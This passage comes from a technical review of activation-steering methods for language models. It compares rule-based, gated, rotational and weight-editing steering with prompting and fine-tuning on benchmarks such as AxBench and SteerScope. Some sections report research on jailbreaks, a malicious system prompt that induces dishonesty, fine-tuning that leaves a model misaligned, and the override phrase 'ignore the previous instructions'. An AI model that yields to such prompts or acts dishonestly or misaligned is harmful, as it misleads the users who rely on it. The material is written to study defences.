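| −1 | 8 | 5.6 | 8 |

StTP pushes a token just below the boundary with nearly full strength, while StMP pushes it only slightly. Many neutral tokens in Llama lie near or below the honesty boundary, which is why StTP lowered its MMLU score by about 16 points and StMP by only about 3.

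In Qwen3.6 27B, StTP lost less than one point under honesty steering, so the problem depends on where neutral text falls in a particular model's activations. The regression is trained only on honest and dishonest replies, so nothing keeps neutral text on the safe side. Adding neutral examples, as DSAS does, might help, but the paper doesn't test this.

The table shows Llama's results at the chosen strengths. With the malicious prompt and no steering, Llama scored 24 for honesty and 25 for compassion, on scales from 0 to 100.

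| Target | Method | Target score | Coherence | Loss on MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | SwFC | 75 | 89 | about 13 |
| Honesty | StTP | 77 | 87 | about 16 |
| Honesty | StMP | 62 | 89 | about 3 |
| Compassion | SwFC | 78 | 87 | about 7 |
| Compassion | StTP | 75 | 91 | about 4 |
| Compassion | StMP | 71 | 95 | 0.1 |

This isn't a comparison at equal effect, because StMP restored less honesty and compassion than the other two. Some of its advantage on MMLU may simply come from weaker steering. Three other results make a better case for the selective rules:

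- On MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, SwFC and StMP scored almost the same at these settings (77.1% and 75.5%, up from 53.6%), although SwFC costs about 10 points more on MMLU.
- In Qwen3.6 27B, StTP and StMP restored more compassion than SwFC (77 and 78, against 71) and also did less harm to MMLU accuracy.
- When the researchers steered Llama away from abusive language, SwFC and StTP scored 85 and 83 for the target. On ordinary instructions, a judge preferred the replies under SwFC to the unsteered model's only 6% of the time, compared with 44% to 51% for StTP across its range of strengths. A score of 50% would mean no loss. The judge's comparison used a slightly later layer than the target scores did.

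The selective rules also degraded replies less in long conversations. Under compassion steering, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% over ten turns with SwFC but stayed stable with StMP.

All these results come from steering every token, including those in the malicious prompt. When the researchers steered only the generated tokens, honesty in Llama fell to between 38 and 42 for all three methods. They suggest that steering the prompt's activations weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to write. Steering only the first few generated tokens, which works well for some behaviours, may therefore be a poor choice against a malicious prompt.

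None of the three rules slowed the model measurably. Generating a token took about 61 milliseconds with or without steering.

### Copying the pushes that a prompt produces

An instruction in the prompt also changes a model's activations, often without much damage. *Steer Like the LLM* measures this change by running the same reply through the model with and without the instruction, then subtracting one set of activations from the other. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, a pattern that constant steering can't reproduce.

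Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) imitates it with a gate:

h ← h + α · ReLU(w · h + b) · z

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If w · h + b is −1.2, 0.3 and 2 for three tokens, their gates are 0, 0.3 and 2. Many tokens can therefore receive no push, while others receive a very strong one.

Gradient descent finds the vector z together with w and b. In the main version, training makes the steered activations match the ones the instruction produced, at the steered layer and all later ones. For each trait, the model first answers 20 questions under five instructions, ten times each, which gives 1,000 replies. Judge models then discard replies that are incoherent or don't show the trait, and PSR learns from the rest.

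The test adjusted α for each method until its replies scored 80 out of 100 for coherence, then compared how strongly the replies showed the trait. The trait scores below, also out of 100, are averages across evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with steering at one layer.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, constant strength | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
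| Trained vector, constant strength | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Trained vector with gate (PSR) | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |

This gain comes at equal coherence, but the gate explains only part of it. In the two Llama models, training the vector accounts for most of the improvement, and the gate adds 10 to 12 points. When the researchers steered every layer, the gate made little difference. Trained vectors with constant strength and PSR both scored between 96 and 99. The paper suggests that the model can partly redistribute a constant push to the appropriate tokens in later layers.

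The gate was much more useful for formatting instructions. Phi-3-mini followed them 62.8% of the time with a gated vector at one layer, compared with 11.6% with a constant vector and 11.9% with no steering. The researchers trained both vectors to make the desired reply more likely, rather than to match activations. Training to match activations barely worked for some kinds of instruction, which suggests that a single direction can't capture what the prompt does. The researchers fixed α at 1 in this test, so the constant vector might have done better at another strength.

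StMP pushes a token harder the further it is on the wrong side of the boundary, while PSR pushes wherever an instruction would have. Neither paper tests the other's method. The PSR tests measure coherence rather than exam scores, so they don't show whether PSR would protect MMLU accuracy as well as StMP does.

### Rotating instead of adding

Angular Steering (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates the activation within a plane related to the behaviour, which changes its direction but not its length. Selective Steering also uses rotation. The case for rotation rests on the assumptions that a concept depends on an activation's direction and that keeping the length unchanged protects the quality of the generated text. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested both assumptions in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*.

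They split each activation into a part along the steering direction s and a part at right angles to it. If r is the activation's length and u is the direction of the second part (s and u both have length 1), rotating the activation until its cosine with s equals γ gives

h ← r(γs + √(1 − γ²) u)

Addition can reach the same direction, but it leaves the part along u unchanged and makes the activation longer. For an activation that starts at right angles to s, the two methods compare as follows, with all lengths given as multiples of r:

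| Target cosine γ | Vector to add | Total length after addition | Part along u after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 1.40 | 0.71 |

Rotation increases the concept's share of the activation and shrinks everything else. The shrinkage is slight at γ = 0.3, but at γ = 0.7 the rest of the activation loses 29% of its length.

Aparin and Gaintseva steered truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, intervening at 75% of each model's depth. In support of the first assumption, classifiers given only an activation's direction recognised the concepts about as well as classifiers given the whole activation, while those given only its length did little better than chance.

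The second assumption failed for large rotations. Rotation was effective at moderate angles and already reached the highest task scores at γ = 0.5. But at higher values of γ, keeping the original length raised perplexity on Wikipedia text much more than using addition to reach the same angle, and it also lowered MMLU accuracy more.

To isolate the effect of length, they kept the angle at γ = 0.7 and made the rotated activations 20% longer. This cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 with nearly the same behavioural effect, as task scores changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. The 20% increase was the largest they tried and gave the lowest perplexity in every run at that angle, so a larger increase might work even better.

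They suggest that a longer activation has more room for information other than the concept. This is doubtful, because lengthening the activation scales the concept and everything else equally, and normalisation removes the extra length before the next block processes the activation. Length can still matter when later blocks add their outputs to the stream, since those outputs then make up a smaller share of the total. If steering has disturbed the later blocks, a longer activation might limit the harm they do, but nobody has tested this.

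Keeping each activation's length fixed doesn't guarantee that steering is safe. Aparin and Gaintseva found that shrinking each activation back to its original length after constant addition hardly changed the results. Turning every token's activation by the same angle preserves length too, but it gave much higher perplexity at large strengths. How a method distributes the turn over the tokens therefore also matters.

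### Moving the change into the weights

Constant steering adds v whatever the model is doing. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use the steering vector to find the attention heads and MLP neurons that already contribute to a behaviour, and then edit their weights. If W is the matrix through which a component writes to the residual stream, and v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, the edit is

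W ← W + λ v̂ k̂ᵀ, where k̂ = Wᵀv̂ / ‖Wᵀv̂‖

For an input x, the component originally writes v̂ · Wx along the steering direction. Multiplying out the edit shows that it now writes

(1 + λ / ‖Wᵀv̂‖) · (v̂ · Wx)

A positive λ therefore amplifies the component's existing output along v̂, and a negative λ weakens or reverses it. If the component has no output along v̂ for some input, the edit changes nothing for that input.

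The size of λ depends on g, the cosine between the steering vector and the component's output for an average input:

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − t, 0) / s

The user chooses t and s through two settings that control how many components change and by how much. With t = 0.16 and s = 0.04, a component with g = 0.10 is unchanged, one with g = 0.20 gets λ = 1, and one with g = −0.30 gets λ = −3.5.

The edits had to leave weak components alone. When Sun and colleagues edited all components in Llama 2 7B, including the weak ones, the model refused almost no harmful requests and its average score on three ability benchmarks fell to 6.3%. The best edits for refusal and truthfulness mostly changed a small number of attention heads. Shortening a model's reasoning required editing many MLP neurons across the network, which may be why steering at a single layer barely shortened it.

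The next table shows the average percentage of harmful requests refused across two jailbreak attacks and the average accuracy on the three ability benchmarks. The AUSteer method scales selected units inside the model.

| Model | Method | Refusal | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | No steering | 49.9 | 35.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Inference-time intervention | 70.5 | 27.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | AUSteer | 87.5 | 16.0 |
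| Llama 2 7B | Steer2Edit | 88.2 | 28.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | No steering | 66.6 | 51.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | Constant steering | 79.4 | 37.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | Steer2Edit | 97.0 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | No steering | 73.9 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Constant steering | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Steer2Edit | 98.2 | 76.0 |

Steer2Edit kept 12 points more ability than AUSteer at a nearly equal effect. Most of its other gains are stronger effects at the same loss of ability. In the Qwen model, for example, Steer2Edit produced 13 points more refusal than constant steering, and both left ability at 76.0%. Sun and colleagues report that, at matched ability, Steer2Edit outperformed the best steering method by an average of 17.2% for safety, 9.8% for truthfulness and 12.2% for shorter reasoning.

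Strong control still had side effects in the Llama models. The 70B model's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. The edited 7B model also refused 66.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 60.1%. Constant steering with about the same rate of mistaken refusals blocked only 60.5% of the attacks.

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from editing weights. Steer2Edit also chooses its components differently from the other methods, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with inference-time intervention and AUSteer doesn't separate the effect of this choice from the effect of editing weights. Their method also has three settings to tune, which gives it more chances to find a good combination than a method where only the strength can be tuned.

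The edits need no gradient training, and the search for settings takes minutes. The edited model runs at normal speed on standard software. However, the user can no longer adjust the strength of the behaviour for each request.

### Steering during training

Steering can also stop fine-tuning from introducing a trait. A persona vector, which Anthropic researchers described in 2025, is a difference-of-means vector for a character trait, built automatically from a written description of that trait. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a user can counter unwanted changes by subtracting the vector whenever the fine-tuned model runs, or by adding it during fine-tuning.

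Adding the vector for an unwanted trait during training may reduce how much of that trait the model learns. Suppose the training examples are slightly sycophantic, and the model would have to shift its activations by 3v to match them, where v is the sycophancy vector. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce this shift. If the researcher adds 3v throughout training, the activations are already shifted, so the weights don't need to change to produce the shift. When the researcher removes the vector afterwards, most of the sycophancy should disappear too.

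The finished model then runs without steering, so it avoids the damage that constant steering does to replies. The researcher has to control the training and know which trait to guard against. The method could also block useful learning that lies along the same direction, such as politeness that overlaps with sycophancy.

Steering may only partly correct a model that fine-tuning has made misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice lowered its honesty score on MASK from 56.3% to 46.2% and made 40.7% of its answers to other questions misaligned. Steering with an honesty vector from the original model raised the MASK score well above its original level, to 79.4% with StTP and 74.6% with StMP. But 24.2% of the answers to the other questions were still misaligned with StTP, and 20.8% with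 StMP.

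## How does steering compare with prompting and fine-tuning?

A good prompt usually brings a topic into a model's answers with less damage than steering. The best steering methods can push a topic harder than a prompt, but they also harm the answers more. Steering has done better than prompting at reducing toxic language, and it can keep working when a user's message overrides written instructions. Fine-tuning on examples also beats simple steering vectors at adding topics, but it needs new training for each topic.

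### AxBench and its score

Many comparisons of the three approaches follow the benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in January 2025 in *AxBench*. It has 500 concepts, which come from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. Gemma 2 2B or 9B answers ordinary instructions while each method tries to bring a concept into the answer, even if the concept has nothing to do with the question. A judge model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it contains the concept (C), how relevant it is to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean

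3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or zero if any of the three is zero. Some invented answers show why this is better than an ordinary average:

| Answer | C | I | F | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer without the concept | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Good answer that hints at the concept | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Clumsy answer full of the concept | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
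| The concept's name in an endless loop | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

The harmonic mean gives a score of zero both to a method that does nothing and to broken text. An ordinary average would give them two-thirds and one-third of the maximum, respectively.

Prompting had the highest average score in AxBench, at 0.894. Another language model wrote the instruction for each concept. LoReFT, which trains small edits to the activations at several layers, scored 0.741, and ReFT-r1, which trains a single steering vector, scored 0.543. Difference of means scored 0.239, and sparse autoencoder features scored 0.165.

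These scores depend on the judge. In a check with five people, any two people's ratings correlated at 0.57 on average, and the judge's ratings correlated with people's at 0.58. The judge is therefore about as reliable as another human rater, but people agree only moderately on what counts as fluent or on topic. Prompting also has a built-in advantage, because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

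### What newer methods changed

The poor result for sparse autoencoder features was partly due to the choice of features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches from each site and chose a separate strength for each feature. In Gemma 2 9B, features from several sites then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. Prompting still scored higher. Part of the gain probably came from easier concepts, since a tag such as "baseball" is simpler than many feature labels, and prompting's score rose too.

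Better training also improved steering vectors. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) presented RePS, a method that trains on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training raises the probability of the answer with the concept relative to the other when the vector is added, and does the reverse when the vector's direction is removed from the activations. RePS substantially narrowed the gap with prompting on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

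By 2026, some steering methods had outscored prompting on AxBench. FLAS, the method in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trains a network that takes a description of the concept as input and moves the activation in several small steps. On concepts it had not been trained on, it scored 1.015 in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting. In the 9B model, its lead was only 0.022 (1.113 against 1.091). PSR, which imitates the changes a prompt makes to activations, also beat prompting when it steered every layer. According to *Steer Like the LLM*, the gain came from stronger expression of the concept, while the 2B model's answers became less relevant to the instruction.

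### SteerScope: a wider count of side effects

AxBench measures only two side effects, so a method can score well on it and still damage a model's knowledge or safety. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, therefore built SteerScope, which they released in October. It compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma 2 models with 15 measures. One of these measures how strongly answers express the concept, and eleven cover side effects:

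- relevance, fluency and the ability to follow checkable instructions
- knowledge, language understanding and mathematics
- truthfulness and two kinds of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

The other three measure how well steering transfers to other languages and how much it depends on the training examples.

Yang and colleagues summarise side effects by dividing the loss on each of the eleven measures by that measure's range and averaging the results. Steering every layer with PSR raised concept expression in the 9B model by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average side effect of 12% of the range. In both models, any steering method that made the model express concepts more strongly than prompting did also had a larger average side effect.

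The next table gives more detail for 50 concepts in the 2B model, with each method at the strength that gave the best AxBench-style score. Changes are in points out of 2. The last column shows how much of the improvement in the overall score remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
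|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| One fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79% |
| PSR at every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

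PSR put 37% more of the concept into the answers than the best prompt did, but reduced their relevance by more than four times as much. Someone who needs more of the concept than the prompt delivers can get it from PSR, LoReFT or LoRA, so prompting isn't the best choice in every case, though a more forceful prompt might have done the same. The gap between the two kinds of prompt shows how much the wording matters.

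Methods that learn from generated text generally had better trade-offs than methods that take a direction straight from activations. In the table, ReFT-r1 and difference of means both add one vector at the same layer, but ReFT-r1 produced more than twice the gain with slightly less harm to fluency, so steering more layers doesn't seem to be the only reason for the advantage. Yang and colleagues suggest that training helps because it provides feedback on the resulting text, which averaging activations can't provide.

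Weak steering sometimes improved scores on tests unrelated to the concept. When Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors in the 2B model, the gains on MMLU disappeared or turned into losses. A small disturbance in an arbitrary direction would not explain this, so the vectors probably overlap with directions that help on the test.

### What SteerScope leaves open

All the single-layer methods steered layer 20, which is at a fractional depth of 0.80 in the 2B model and 0.49 in the 9B model. A depth of 0.80 is much later than the best layer in most sweeps, so the table's results may understate how well difference of means and the other single-layer methods can work. Raj instead picks a layer for each model and behaviour, then sets a limit on the loss of ability. Using that procedure in a comparison with prompting would be a fairer test of simple vectors.

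Both models are also small and date from 2024, and the targets are topics rather than traits such as honesty. Larger models follow instructions better, which should help prompting, but steering may also harm their abilities less.

Averaging eleven measures can hide a serious loss. If accuracy in mathematics fell by 30 points and nothing else changed, the average side effect would be only 0.027. Improvements also cancel losses, so if a model refused everything, its gain on harmful requests would offset its loss on harmless ones.

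Yang and colleagues tested the effect of weighting the measures equally by drawing a million random sets of weights. In over 99.8% of them, no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When they drew weights concentrated on a few measures, the share dropped to 88.6% for the 2B model and 92.1% for the 9B model. The main result is therefore fairly robust, but a user who cares about only one or two abilities might reasonably choose another method.

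### Adding topics and removing toxicity

Prompting did less well when the task was to remove something. In June 2026, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues compared prompting, LoRA fine-tuning and three steering methods (CAA, inference-time intervention and Linear-AcT) in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They used three Qwen3 models and SmolLM3 3B, each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to answer requests.

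One study tested whether models could be made to write about one of 60 concepts, including carrots, golf and the liver, when given vague requests such as "Describe a place". Each combination of model, method and concept produced 1,000 texts. In the base models, whenever steering succeeded in adding the concept, fluency and relevance fell sharply, often because the model repeated itself. CAA had the best balance of the three steering methods. Prompting and fine-tuning produced texts that were more fluent and more clearly about the concept.

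In the instruction-tuned models that Macocco and colleagues tested, steered texts were fluent and relevant but hardly more likely to mention the concept than unsteered ones. Other evidence suggests that this failure isn't general, which matters because people mostly use instruction-tuned models. Panickssery and colleagues steered chat models successfully, and the Gemma models in SteerScope are instruction-tuned too. Macocco and colleagues used one setting for each method and model, and they applied CAA to the outputs of the attention blocks instead of the residual stream. Stronger steering or a different intervention point might have worked.

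The removal test covered only toxicity, using prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. All three steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or fine-tuning did, and the effect also appeared, though more weakly, in instruction-tuned models. The prompting method used simple requests to avoid harmful language, so a better prompt might close the gap. The toxicity judge was also told to ignore coherence, so a garbled reply could count as a success.

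### Why low perplexity doesn't guarantee fluent text

Across 48 combinations of model and method, Macocco and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0 between a judge's fluency ratings and the perplexity that a second model gave the steered text. The main reason is that repetitive text gets a low perplexity even though it isn't fluent. For example, if the second model gives the first three words of a text a probability of 0.01 each, and the text then repeats those three words nine times with a probability of 0.95 for each word, the perplexity is about 1.7. A normal ten-word sentence with three words at 0.01 and seven at 0.4 has a perplexity of about 7.6.

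Real examples from the study follow the same pattern. The last column shows the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.3 | 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences on carrots as food | 5.2 | 0.58 |
| Opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit | 17.5 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.3 | 0.86 |

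The worst text has the lowest perplexity, and the odd but grammatical question has the highest. Perplexity was also misleading for the fine-tuned models, because their ornate style raised it without making the text less fluent.

The type-token ratio had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency, because most of the broken texts were loops, which use few different words. The ratio would miss other kinds of damage, such as scrambled word order, which leaves it unchanged. Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would be sensitive enough for methods that cause subtler harm. The finding also doesn't affect tests of perplexity on human-written text.

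### Steering together with a prompt

Prompts and steering vectors can be used together. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested them separately and in combination on summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. It used difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, reading difficulty and toxicity in 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The results for news summaries by the 1-billion-parameter Llama show the range of each method. Higher scores mean more positive sentiment or more focus on the topic.

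| Method | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, α = −2 | −0.55 | 0.02 |
| Steering, α = −1 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| Prompt against the target | −0.30 | 0.13 |
| Neutral prompt | −0.08 | 0.14 |
| Prompt for the target | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Steering, α = 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Steering, α = 2 | 0.79 | 0.25 |

At a strength of 1, steering had about the same effect as a prompt, and at 2 it had a much larger effect. In larger models the two methods were about equally effective. Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries, but steering at strengths above 2 damaged it badly. The model first invented facts to fit the target, such as happy events that weren't in the article, and at higher strengths it repeated words associated with the target. For toxicity, quality dropped sharply at strengths above 1.

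Braun and colleagues found that steering needed less strength when the prompt included a matching instruction. In Gemma 3 12B, a strength of 0.5 with the instruction shifted sentiment about as far as a strength of 1.5 without it. At the same strength, the combination harmed the text more than steering alone, especially above 1, so its advantage comes from allowing a lower strength. Braun and colleagues conclude that the combination gives the best trade-off at moderate strengths. *Steer Like the LLM* found that adding steering to a prompt made models follow instructions better than the prompt alone, with some loss of coherence.

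Results differ on how model size affects steering. Braun and colleagues found that larger models were easier to steer and were damaged less, while Macocco and colleagues found that steering became less effective from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest. The two teams used different intervention points and tasks, and only Braun and colleagues varied the steering strength.

### When steering has the advantage

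Steering gives finer control than prompting. A user can raise the steering strength α from 1 to 1.2, but cannot use a prompt to ask for a slightly more cheerful summary with the same precision. Fine-tuning with LoRA offers control similar to steering, because the user can scale the matrices it adds.

A steering vector also takes up no space in the prompt, and a user can't cancel it by writing "ignore the previous instructions". Wu, Yu and colleagues used jailbreaks to try to make models mention a concept they had been told or steered to avoid. The jailbreaks overcame the written instruction but not the trained interventions. But steering for other purposes has often made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Steering can also counteract a harmful instruction. For example, it restored much of Llama 3.3 70B's honesty under a malicious system prompt.

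A prompt is much easier for a one-off request, because steering needs access to the model's activations and a set of examples. In SteerScope, difference of means kept a large share of its modest effect with only a few examples, while PSR and LoRA needed more to approach their full effect. Separate LoRA adapters are awkward for a service that offers many behaviours at once, because merging each into the weights is impractical and switching between them adds computation. Steering needs only one stored vector per behaviour and one addition per token at the steered layer.
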